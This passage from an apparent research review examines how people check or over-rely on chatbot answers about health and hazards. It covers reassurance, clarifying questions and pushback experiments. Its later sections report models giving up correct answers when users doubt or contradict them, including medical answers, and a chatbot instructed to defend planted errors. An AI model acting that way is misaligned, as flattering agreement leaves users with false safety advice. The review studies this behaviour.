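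The researchers told participants judging the trivia answers not to look anything up, so the results don't show whether long or confident answers reduce checking. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which adding explanations to AI answers led people to rate the answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and accept more wrong answers. Of the cues discussed here, explanations have the clearest evidence of reducing checking, at least when checking means asking the system again. Other features may have a similar effect, such as clarifying questions that make users feel understood, or the polish of a finished document, which users question less.

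### Trust in human professionals

This seems to conflict with evidence that people trust human professionals more than AI. Landrum's participants rated the human nurse's competence at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.88 for ChatGPT and 4.82 for the AI nurse. If people think a chatbot is less competent than a professional, we might expect them to treat its advice with caution.

Although the AI sources ranked below the nurse, both scored above the middle of the competence scale, and participants on average thought the fictional person should follow the AI advice. On that question, the nurse scored only 0.14 points higher than ChatGPT on a four-point scale.

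The strength of this preference also varies from person to person. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical people tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18) and came from an exploratory analysis, so the analysis needs repeating. Landrum told Dolan that if the result holds up, AI nurses might reach people who seldom go to medical professionals. Those people would also be less likely to have a professional correct a bad answer.

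Landrum also cautioned that the experiment didn't test whether people can tell right advice from wrong, and that someone with a real health scare might respond differently. All the advice about eggs and chest pain was accurate, so rejecting it because it came from ChatGPT would have been underreliance. Preferring nurses may protect people from a chatbot's mistakes, but this experiment couldn't show whether it does.

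People may not prefer a human adviser to an AI when the human lacks a professional title. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with an AI chatbot or another person before deciding, while a third group received no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). The AI advisers had shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Donation decisions did not differ between the three groups, so participants' greater trust in the AI did not give it more influence over their decisions.

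Conversely, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed warnings about a sycophantic AI changed people's opinion of it but did not make them reliably less susceptible to its advice. The donation result may also understate a chatbot's influence on safety decisions. A donation depends largely on what a person cares about, which they already know, whereas someone asking why an alarm has stopped doesn't know the answer.

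## How relief affects further questions

People can stop looking for information because an answer is welcome as well as because it is convincing. Someone who asks whether a smell of gas is dangerous usually hopes to hear that it isn't, and may be so relieved by a "no" that they never consider whether the answer is right.

The hypothesis is that worry makes a person ask questions, and they stop asking when a reassuring answer lowers the worry. A false all-clear has the same effect as a true one because it brings as much relief. Relief is different from the sufficiency threshold, which is a level of confidence. Reading that they must leave the house may make a person certain of the danger and more worried than before. Someone who reads that the alarm's battery is low may feel much better while still being unsure why the alarm stopped. If relief matters in its own right, this second person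 will ask fewer questions than their confidence alone would predict.

### Fear that suddenly ends

The most relevant experiments did not involve AI. *“Fear-Then-Relief” Procedure for Producing Compliance* (Dolinski and Nawrat, 1998) tested how people respond to requests just after a fear proves groundless. In one experiment, a researcher blew a police whistle while people were jaywalking. The jaywalkers turned round, saw no police officer and carried on. Another researcher then asked them to spend ten minutes on a questionnaire, outdoors on a cold day. According to *Generate This Specific Sequence of Emotions*, a chapter in a popular book on persuasion, 59% agreed, compared with 46% of jaywalkers who had heard no whistle and 41% of people walking along the pavement.

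The difference was larger among drivers who had parked illegally. A group of 100 found a leaflet under a windscreen wiper that looked like a fine but was an advertisement or an appeal for blood donors, and 62 of them agreed to fill in a questionnaire about traffic. Only 37 of another 100 agreed when the same leaflet was taped to the car door, where the police never leave fines. Of the 50 drivers who found no leaflet, 18 agreed.

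Fear alone seems to have the opposite effect from relief. *Two for the seesaw* (Dolinski, 2011) describes a laboratory experiment in which some school students expected electric shocks. Those who then learned they would be throwing darts instead were the most willing to help a charity. Those who still expected shocks were less willing than students who had never expected any.

The experiment most relevant to follow-up questions also used jaywalkers and a whistle. A researcher with a collection box asked for money and gave either no reason, an empty reason ("we have to collect as much money as possible") or a real one (a holiday camp for disabled children).

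| Reason given | Gave at once, after whistle | Gave at once, no whistle | Asked a question, after whistle | Asked a question, no whistle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 11.3% | 20% | 49% |
| Empty | 76.0% | 15.1% | 8% | 57% |
| Real | 71.9% | 58.5% | – | – |

Among people who had heard the whistle, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, and few asked what the money was for. Part of the drop in questions occurred because people who gave at once had no need to ask. But among those who did not give at once, only about a third of the people who had heard the whistle asked anything, compared with 55% to 67% of those who had not heard it.

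According to Dolinski, fear prepares a person to freeze or run. When the threat disappears, that plan is useless and no new one has replaced it, so the person briefly falls back on habit. In a later experiment that supports this, a man who appeared to be blind grabbed shoppers by the shoulder and then apologised, and 53% of them agreed to help a stranger with a questionnaire. When the man also asked how long it was until a certain time, which they had to calculate, only 30% agreed, the same as among shoppers he had not touched.

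The sudden change in emotion may matter more than the pleasant feeling of relief, though. The same researchers later phoned people with news of a refund or an unpaid bill, then told them it was another customer's. Learning that the refund wasn't theirs also made people more likely to obey a pointless instruction, although such effects were generally weaker than those of fear followed by relief.

These experiments also differ from asking a chatbot. There was no police officer, so the jaywalkers were right to feel relieved, and the request they failed to question came from someone else. The results therefore show that relieved people examine the next thing they hear less carefully, but not that they fail to check the reassurance itself. They apply most directly to whatever follows the reassurance in a chatbot's answer. If an answer begins "this is probably just the battery" and ends with advice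 to leave if anyone has a headache, the user may be least attentive when they reach that important advice.

### After an all-clear

False reassurance can mean being told that something is safe when it is not, or reading an all-clear as covering more than it does. Medical research offers examples of both. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviews what people do about possible cancer symptoms after an earlier investigation has found no cancer. Of the 1,442 papers screened, 19 dealt with the question, and 14 of those used qualitative methods such as interviews.

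Many patients said they had delayed seeking help because an earlier result had reassured them. One did nothing about bleeding for about two years after a clear colonoscopy. Another said each of her four benign biopsies had left her less concerned about the next lump. In an Australian survey of 3,005 women, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a breast lump was having already seen a doctor about it (15.7%). Reassurance could last for years and extend to new symptoms. In a later interview study, *Unintended consequences of an 'all-clear' diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, some people thought they should disregard their symptoms, although these were persisting or getting worse.

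Other patients delayed for a different reason, which Renzi and colleagues call undersupport. A doctor had dismissed their symptoms, and they were afraid of looking like hypochondriacs if they went back. They stayed away without feeling relieved, so a delay after an all-clear doesn't always mean the patient was reassured. This cause of delay is probably weaker with chatbots, which people can ask again without embarrassment.

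The evidence for cause and effect is weak. Half the studies had 45 or fewer participants, most relied on people's memories, and most lacked a control group. Many participants already knew they had cancer, and a patient who blames an old test result may be covering up guilt about ignoring a symptom. The interviews also leave out most of the people whose all-clear was correct. These people are the majority, since more than 80% of people sent for urgent cancer investigations do not have cancer.

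One of the larger differences was among 242 people with bowel cancer, whose diagnosis took 10.2 months if a doctor had first diagnosed something else and 2.4 months if not. But a wrong diagnosis delays the right one even if the patient keeps coming back, so the figures don't show how much of the extra time was due to reassurance.

A chatbot's all-clear should carry less weight than a clear colonoscopy, but people can apply either one to later symptoms it didn't cover. A parent who hears on Monday that a rash can wait may still be relying on that answer on Thursday, when the child has a fever. The answer may have been correct on Monday, but the parent would have to notice that the question has changed, and relief gives them little reason to.

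### When relief fades

For some people, reassurance leads to more questions. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a person has distressing, unwanted thoughts and feels driven to do things that relieve the distress, such as checking a lock or asking someone whether everything is all right. People with health anxiety, a persistent fear of serious illness, may seek reassurance about their bodies in a similar way. The relief is brief, and when doubt returns, the person asks again because asking helped last time.

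In a 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Golden and Aboujaoude propose that repeated chatbot use can strengthen this cycle by reinforcing avoidance, which stops people from learning that they could have coped without an answer. Their framework is based on clinical observation and early research, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, adds that a friend eventually points out that they have already answered the question, while a chatbot may answer it again.

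Some people recognise the cycle in themselves. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 Reddit posts about AI from a forum on OCD, and 31 described compulsions that involved AI. People asked chatbots for reassurance, confessed things to them or had them make decisions. One person wrote that their friends probably thought they were getting better, when they had only started sending the same worries to ChatGPT. Another found it harder to stop asking ChatGPT than to stop searching Google, because ChatGPT addressed the exact details of a fear. Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI and was the only person to categorise them, so the results are weak evidence about people with OCD in general.

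*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) examines three years of records kept by Pan, who has panic disorder, including 87 conversations with ChatGPT. In one, Pan reported a high blood pressure reading, and ChatGPT said that the number alone was not an emergency. He measured again, and eventually admitted to more than 30 readings in half an hour. In another, ChatGPT told him when he could stop monitoring his blood pressure, and his next message asked whether it was stable now.

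Some of the reassurance lasted. After ChatGPT explained that fast breathing can make the hands and feet go numb, Pan gradually stopped fearing that symptom. This relief may have lasted because he could apply the explanation himself the next time, whereas a normal reading applied only to the moment he took it. But the same conversation also mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which current guidance advises against.

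Relief can end one person's questions but lead another to ask more, and the difference takes time to appear. Both may stop asking right after a reassuring answer. An hour or a day later, the person who can live with "it's probably fine" has moved on, while the person who finds any remaining uncertainty threatening has started to doubt again and has learned that asking brings relief. Counting questions over the first five minutes could therefore show that relief reduces them, while counting over a month could show the opposite.

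Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, puts the second effect into an equation. In this model, the chance that a person sends another query rises with several things, including

*β*ᵤ × unresolved uncertainty + *β*ᵣ × temporary relief

Both coefficients are positive, so relief makes another query more likely. This doesn't necessarily contradict the hypothesis, because a reassuring answer usually also reduces uncertainty, which makes another query less likely. The model predicts fewer questions if the fall in uncertainty outweighs the effect of relief, and more otherwise. Adhikari has not estimated the coefficients, so the equation can't show which outcome is more common.

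Asking more questions doesn't necessarily protect people from a wrong answer, because someone who asks the same chatbot ten times whether a mole is harmless may get the same wrong answer each time.

### Which errors come to light

If relief removes the reason to check, users will discover a chatbot's false warnings more often than its false reassurances. Suppose it wrongly says that an alarm means carbon monoxide. The user goes outside and calls the fire service, whose crew measures the air and finds no carbon monoxide. The user has had an unpleasant hour but knows about the mistake. If the chatbot wrongly blames the battery, the user goes back to bed without anyone measuring the air.

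Checking alarming answers more often than reassuring ones also distorts what people learn about the chatbot. Suppose it gives 100 wrong answers about hazards, 50 too alarming and 50 too reassuring. If users check 80% of the alarming answers and 10% of the reassuring ones, and every check exposes the mistake, they discover 40 false alarms and five false reassurances. Nearly nine in ten of the errors they know about are false alarms, so the chatbot seems far too cautious even though it is wrong equally often in both directions. Users might then start to ignore its warnings in particular, if they turn against a source after seeing its errors, as Dietvorst's participants did.

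These percentages are invented, and the asymmetry has exceptions. Some false reassurances come to light, as when a child with a "harmless" rash gets worse. People never discover many false alarms, because they take the precaution instead of checking the answer. A person who throws away leftover rice on a chatbot's advice, for example, won't find out that it was safe to eat. Someone who badly wants to stay in bed may also challenge an alarming answer until they get a more comforting one.

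A false alarm can do harm even after somebody catches it. If a chatbot wrongly sends a person to a doctor, the visit ends in the kind of all-clear that Renzi and colleagues studied. The patient may then be too reassured or too embarrassed to go back when the next symptom appears. The review by Renzi and colleagues is the closest evidence on how the effects of false alarms and false reassurance differ, but it covers only what happens after an all-clear and doesn't compare the two kinds of error.

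### How to test the hypothesis

None of these studies measured people's worry before and after an AI answer and then counted their follow-up questions. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes an audit of nine chatbots in 810 conversations, some with a simulated user who had OCD. Such an audit can show that a chatbot gives reassurance too freely, but not how relief affects further questions, because a simulated user has no worry to relieve. Wang's tests of four models have the same limit. They showed that reassurance likely to feed the cycle was common, but not whether anyone returned for more reassurance.

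A direct test would have to separate relief from confidence. Researchers could invent a fire risk in a model of phone charger and recruit people who own that model and people who don't. Everyone would ask a chatbot about the risk and receive the same reassuring answer, for example that the fault affects only older chargers. For half of each group, a linked safety notice would contradict the answer, so a follow-up question or a click would expose the error. Participants would rate their worry and their confidence before and after the answer, and researchers would record what they asked or opened next.

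The two theories make opposite predictions about the owners. If only the sufficiency threshold matters, owners should ask more questions than the others, because they have more at stake and should want to be surer before they stop. If relief cuts the search short, they should ask fewer, just as the jaywalkers who had heard a whistle asked fewer questions than those who hadn't, and they should stop equally soon whether the answer is right or wrong. Both effects could occur at once and cancel out, so the ratings are needed to tell them apart. Among owners who are equally confident after the answer, the relief hypothesis predicts that those whose worry has fallen most will ask the fewest questions.

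A further group of owners should receive an alarming answer that is also wrong, to test whether people catch alarming errors more often. Another group should have to wait ten minutes before asking anything else. If Dolinski is right that the thoughtless state passes quickly, people should ask more questions after the wait.

Participants would have to learn the truth before they went home, so this experiment couldn't show what happens when relief fades over several days. That would take a diary study in which people recorded their worries, what they asked and whether they asked again. It would need to include people with and without health anxiety, since an average across both groups could hide a fall in further questions in one and a rise in the other.

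## Rereading, follow-up questions and pushing back

A person who doubts a chatbot's answer can reread it, ask for more detail or ask the chatbot whether it is sure, all without leaving the chat. Each of these is a more limited check than it feels. Rereading exposes an error only if the answer conflicts with something the reader already knows or has in front of them. Challenging the answer helps only if the chatbot changes its wrong answers more readily than its right ones.

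### What clarifying questions do to rereading

Chatbots increasingly ask a question or two before they answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that this leads people to examine the answer less, although it should also improve the answer. Their 180 participants each made three everyday decisions with a chatbot's help, such as renting a flat or choosing earbuds for cycling. A brief on the screen listed three firm requirements for each decision, and the chatbot's answer had a paragraph on each requirement. Two of the three answers each participant received contained one paragraph that broke its requirement. Participants could accept an answer unchanged or mark paragraphs they wanted changed. For half of the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences and tailored its answer to the replies.

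One of the planted errors involved a real hazard. The brief required cycling earbuds that let outside sound through. The chatbot could ask whether the person preferred a pair that wouldn't fall off or one that fit in a pocket. If the person chose the secure fit, it might recommend earbuds with hooks that held them in place but with sealed tips and noise cancelling that blocked the sound of traffic. The answer included this information, so anyone who compared it with the brief could see the problem.

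| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time spent deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Gap between right and wrong | 22 points | 24 points |
| Confidence in using the answer (0 to 100) | 61 | 68 |

With the questions, acceptance rose by 15 points for right answers and 13 points for wrong ones, so the gap between them grew by only 2 points. People became more accepting in general but were little better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A general warning has the opposite effect, making people less accepting of right and wrong answers alike.

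Part of the increase was justified, because the tailored answers suited people better. Requests for a change based on personal preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%. This also makes the figure for wrong answers harder to interpret, since someone in the group without questions might have rejected a wrong answer over a preference without noticing its error. People named the actual error in 30% of wrong answers, down from 38%, but that difference could be due to chance.

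The comparison within the group that answered questions is more informative. When the error was in a topic the chatbot had asked about, people accepted the answer 60% of the time and named the error 23% of the time. When it was in a topic the chatbot had not asked about, they accepted the answer 43% of the time and named the error 37% of the time. People may have treated a topic as settled once they had discussed it, or they may have looked less closely at a paragraph that visibly followed their wishes. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Participants who had answered questions also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, though they didn't trust the assistant more.

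This is a problem for safety advice, because a good answer about a carbon monoxide alarm may depend on asking whether anyone has a headache. At the acceptance rates in the table, people would still accept fewer wrong answers overall if such questions cut the chatbot's error rate by at least a quarter. The experiment's questions were only about preferences, so they did not prevent the planted errors, but a question about symptoms might prevent many errors.

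The planted errors were also the kind that rereading can expose. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted a linked source. Zheng and colleagues therefore left factual errors out of the main experiment. "The battery is probably low" is a factual claim, and a user could reread it repeatedly without finding anything wrong.

### Suspecting an error and noticing one

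At the end of the experiment, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Their replies divide the 360 wrong answers as follows:

| What the participant reported | Number of answers | Kept the faulty paragraph | Named the error when asking for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed this specific error | 162 | 24% | 72% |
| Suspected a problem | 84 | 90% | 1% |
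| Noticed no problem | 114 | 92% | 4% |

People who only suspected a problem kept the faulty paragraph almost as often as people who had noticed nothing. Based on the table, participants kept about 220 faulty paragraphs, and in slightly more than half of those cases they said they had suspected a problem or noticed the exact error. Going by these self-reports, lack of attention explains only about half of the accepted errors.

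Hindsight may have inflated that share, because participants had just learned what the error was and could easily feel they had suspected it all along. Some who noticed the error and kept the paragraph may not have cared about the requirement, since they weren't going to buy the earbuds or rent the flat. People might be more likely to act on a vague suspicion if the hazard were real. But the same pattern appeared in Holbrook's drone experiments, where people changed their answers but remained about as doubtful as before.

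A specific objection seems much more useful than a general unease. It gives people something to ask about, as the red numbers did when they prompted the car shoppers to make second queries. Without one, people rarely asked for reassurance. They asked the assistant to check a requirement on only 3% of answers, whether or not it had asked them questions first. They also couldn't see what asking would have achieved, because the researchers had written the answers in advance and the assistant never replied.

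### Habits that go with overreliance

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people from two universities converse with a chatbot based on GPT-4 and recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

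The researchers had told the chatbot to include plausible errors, such as the claim that matches are crucial on the moon. They measured overreliance mainly by how many of these errors ended up in a participant's work, but for the ranking task they compared each person's results with and without the chatbot. A computer program then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups with unusually high or low overreliance.

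| Task | Lower overreliance | Higher overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | Pasted text one to three times a minute and sometimes edited it | Pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
| Ranking | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked several items alone | Went back to the chatbot for each item |
| Summary | Made small changes to particular words and sentences | Scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks |

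People with low overreliance also tended to read the task carefully before consulting the chatbot, a pattern that did not appear in the groups with high overreliance. Several said they started with their own idea of the answer. One had a rough outline in mind, and another imagined the trip first. Having their own view gives people something to compare the chatbot's answer with, which rereading requires.

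Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, then typed and retyped a message to the chatbot. Their messages included sensible objections, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", yet these people belonged to a group with high overreliance. One participant described arguing with the chatbot over a disagreement until "it convinced me", which resembles the strong form of automation bias.

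The chatbot had instructions to defend its errors with convincing reasons, so it would not concede them when questioned. The result shows that a persistent chatbot can talk people out of a good objection, but not how often an ordinary one would. The link between the behaviour and the error is also imprecise, because each stretch of activity took its overreliance score from the whole task. A person may have hesitated over one item and been misled about another. The habits may also be symptoms of something else, such as time pressure, since someone running short of the 15 minutes per task would both paste more and check less.

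### How often people question an answer in ordinary use

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude chatbot, looked for signs of scrutiny in real conversations. Its *AI Fluency Index* covers 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. An AI model checked each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use. Anthropic also compared conversations that produced a finished output, such as a document, code or an app, with those that didn't.

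| The user | All conversations | With a finished output | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined or built on earlier answers | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Pointed out missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

When Claude produced finished work, people sent more follow-ups but were less likely to check or question it. A long conversation is therefore poor evidence that the user was being careful, since the follow-ups may only ask for a shorter version, a friendlier tone or a table.

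The drop in checking doesn't prove that polished output makes people less careful. Anthropic suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, and that people may have checked the work outside the chat by testing the code or showing the document to a colleague.

The sample also leaves out the people most relevant to overreliance, those who asked one question, accepted the answer and left. According to a footnote, Anthropic kept only substantive conversations with several exchanges. Including single-question conversations would lower the rates of questioning, since a person who sends only one message can't challenge the reply. If half of all conversations ended after one answer, for example, the share that included a fact check would fall from 8.7% to about 4.4%. But people can also check an answer in their heads or in another browser tab, and the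 Index doesn't measure that. It therefore isn't an estimate of how often people check AI advice, and it doesn't separate safety questions from other uses.

Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation and push back on anything that seems wrong. People questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations in which they refined earlier answers, compared with 3.2% of those in which they didn't. But refining answers may not cause the questioning, because longer conversations give people more chances to question something, and people who care about a task may both refine and question more. Even if the advice makes people challenge more answers, its value depends on how the chatbot responds.

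### What models do when challenged

In an early test, the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?". The models reversed about 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17% on average, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers attribute this sycophancy partly to training on human preferences, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

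To judge whether challenging a model's answers helps, a user needs to know how often the model then corrects wrong answers and how often it abandons right ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) points out that the overall share of reversed answers counts both as the same thing, so that share can't show whether a challenge helps.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted both. They gave four models 200 difficult questions in mathematics and reasoning, then responded to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run, "You are wrong!" Their counts give these rates:

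| Model | Right at first (of 200) | "Are you sure?": right answers abandoned | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers abandoned | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

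Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its right answers when the user expressed doubt, but abandoned 71% of them when the user contradicted it. GPT-5.2 changed its answers more readily when the user expressed doubt than when the user contradicted it. A user can't know in advance which wording a particular model will handle badly. Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages may no longer hold, and some of the rates for wrong answers are based on few cases (Gemini had only 31 to correct).

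The type of question matters as well. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) challenged five models on about 5,000 simpler maths problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers to the solvable problems under all three wordings of the challenge, such as "Shouldn't it be 36?" GPT-4o kept over 99%, but it also repeated more than 70% of its wrong answers. A DeepSeek model corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers but changed 31–43% of its right ones.

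Roughly half of the problems had no solution as stated, and the right response was to say so. These problems are the closest parallel to a safety question that leaves out a crucial symptom. The models usually gave a definite answer anyway, and when challenged, none of them corrected more than about half of these mistakes. GPT-4o repeated roughly three-quarters of them. Asking "are you sure?" is therefore an unreliable way to get a model to point out that information is missing.

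Measurements of the same model can differ greatly. GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% of its right answers in Saadat and Nemzer's test, but Alnasser and colleagues found that it dropped its original claim in only 0.8% of replies to a challenge. They asked 14 models questions about subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged the answers in up to six ways, from "That's baseless" to "That advice could cause real harm". The questions were easy, and about 96% of first answers were correct. Models may be less likely to abandon a well-known fact than the result of a long calculation.

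Huang and Zhang offer some support for this. They tested 11 recent models on short moral dilemmas, asking each question repeatedly to measure consistency. When the user gently disagreed, the models changed their answers about 40 percentage points more often on dilemmas where they had been inconsistent. The models that gave way when a user stated an opposing opinion were mostly different from those that gave way when a user only questioned the answer. GPT-5-mini changed its answers the most in response to an opinion but hardly at all in response to mild doubt. Claude Opus 5 didn't respond measurably to either.

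A model's ability to correct itself also depends on how much it writes before giving its final answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited the length of their replies. When limited to about 70 words, one of them, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. When the limit was ten times as high, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Asking a chatbot to work through the question again may therefore work better than asking for a quick yes or no, although Lee tested only small models on multiple-choice questions.

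The tone of a reply doesn't reliably show whether the chatbot has changed its answer. Across the 32,340 replies that Alnasser and colleagues collected, the models apologised in 33% and otherwise validated the user in many more, but they kept their original claim in 65%. Even among the replies with an apology, 59% kept the claim. Someone who reads "I apologise for the confusion" may think the chatbot has corrected itself when it has repeated the same advice.

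### Pushing towards the answer one wants

People don't always challenge an answer to find mistakes. A tired user who is correctly told to leave the house may reply that it's surely just the alarm's battery. If the chatbot then agrees, it replaces good advice with false reassurance.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, measured how often models abandon correct answers to medical questions when a user pushes back. They asked five openly available models 500 questions and responded to correct answers with a plausible false claim. The models abandoned the correct answer 7% of the time overall, ranging from 0.4% for the most resistant model to 14% for the least. They gave in more often to a user who claimed to be a doctor (9%) than to an ordinary person (5%). They gave in less often when the user cited invented studies, apparently because they examined the evidence more closely.

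These rates are lower than many of those for maths, but in each case the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one that the user already believes and has little reason to check. In one example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a model dropped its correct first diagnosis in a single turn because the patient believed they had "Vorliera syndrome", an invented illness.

Giving the model reliable information doesn't fully prevent this. In Ping's experiment, models that had the verified answer in their instructions still abandoned it 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% for models without it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports larger effects in two models that had all the evidence they needed to answer correctly. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by 12.6 points and the other's by 32.9.

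### What "are you sure?" is worth

A hypothetical example shows how to interpret a chatbot's response to a challenge. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 yes-or-no questions about safety and replies "Are you sure?" to every answer. The chatbot's first answers are wrong 10% of the time. When challenged, it revises 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones.

| | Chatbot revises its answer | Chatbot stands by its answer | Total |
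|---|---|---|---|
| First answer was wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| First answer was right | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

A revision doesn't reliably show that the chatbot's first answer was wrong. The chatbot is three times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, but right answers are so much more common that 75% of the 240 revisions replace a right answer. When it keeps its first answer, there is still about a 5% chance (40 in 760) that the answer is wrong.

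A user who always adopts the chatbot's latest answer therefore does worse than one who never challenges it. They end up with 220 wrong answers, 40 that the chatbot didn't correct and 180 that it changed from right to wrong, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 78%.

Lee gives a general rule for when adopting the latest answer helps. If *a* is the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

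(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

This is positive only when *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). In the invented case, the break-even accuracy is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%, so a chatbot that is right 90% of the time is too accurate for the challenge to help. The more accurate a model's first answers are, the more right answers a challenge can overturn. A more accurate model can still benefit if it rarely abandons right answers, as Gemini 3 Pro did when asked "Are you sure?".

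Figures from Lachenmaier and colleagues show that a real model's response to a plain "Are you sure?" can be a poor guide to whether its first answer was right. The DeepSeek model was right about 95% of the time on solvable problems but abandoned 43% of its right answers when asked, so about nine in ten of its changed answers must have replaced a right one. GPT-4o instead repeated most of its mistakes, so its confirmation lowered the chance of error only from 3% to about 2%.

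### Asking again and checking elsewhere

Challenging the chatbot can still help a user decide which answers to verify against something other than the chatbot. Suppose in the invented case an outside check catches four out of five errors and never contradicts a right answer. The user keeps the chatbot's first answer unless the check shows it is wrong, except in the second row, where they check nothing and adopt the latest answer.

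| What the user does | Outside checks | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first answer | 0 | 100 |
| Asks "are you sure?" and adopts the latest answer | 0 | 220 |
| Asks "are you sure?" and checks only the revised answers | 240 | 52 |
| Checks every answer | 1,000 | 20 |

Checking only the revised answers removes almost half of the errors with about a quarter of the work. A revised answer is therefore best treated as a reason to check another source, not as a correction. Checking only revised answers would be a sensible way to save effort on minor questions, such as whether a shirt will survive a hot wash.

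Pushing back isn't enough when a mistake could cause serious harm. In the earlier example of a $5 phone call that could avert $50,000 of harm, skipping the call made sense only if the chance of error was below 1 in 8,000. An answer the chatbot has stood by still has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the call would prevent about $2,100 of expected harm.

Asking the chatbot repeatedly won't reduce the risk enough. In the invented case, each time the chatbot confirms its answer, the odds that it is wrong halve. It would have to confirm its answer ten times in a row to bring the risk below 1 in 8,000, and that assumes each reply is an independent judgement. In practice, the same model is answering the same question with the same details missing, and its earlier defence of the answer is part of the conversation it is responding to.

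A follow-up can add information rather than only express doubt. For example, "I also have a headache. Does that change your answer?" gives the chatbot the fact that should decide its answer. Most of the experiments on pushback used simple expressions of doubt, unsupported contradictions or false claims, so they don't show how reliably models respond to a true and important detail that the user had left out. Adding such a detail seems likely to work better than asking "are you sure?", but the user has to realise that the headache matters, and anyone who realises that already has enough reason to go outside.

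Chatbots sometimes recommend an outside check when a user challenges them. When Alnasser and colleagues challenged health advice, the models directed the user to another authority, often a doctor, in 57% of replies, compared with 6% for factual questions on any subject. A user who asks for a fact, such as what a chirping alarm means, may therefore be less likely to get a referral than one who asks what to do.

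The most valuable checks use evidence that the chatbot didn't have. A second chatbot is a weak check if the user pastes in the same question, because the question still leaves out the headache. The alarm's manual is better, since it lists what each pattern of beeps means for that model. If called out, a fire crew can measure the carbon monoxide in the air, and the reading doesn't depend on how the user worded the question.

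## What people do with AI advice about health and physical safety

In a Pew survey, 15% of American adults had used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor. A poll by the health policy organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), implies a share of about 13%.

What people do with AI health advice is hard to study because researchers can't give bad advice to someone with real chest pain. Most of the evidence comes from people deciding what to do about symptoms they have only read about.

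### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, with 1,298 participants in the UK. Participants were asked to imagine that they were at home with a set of symptoms. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and naming any one of these counted as correct.

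Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
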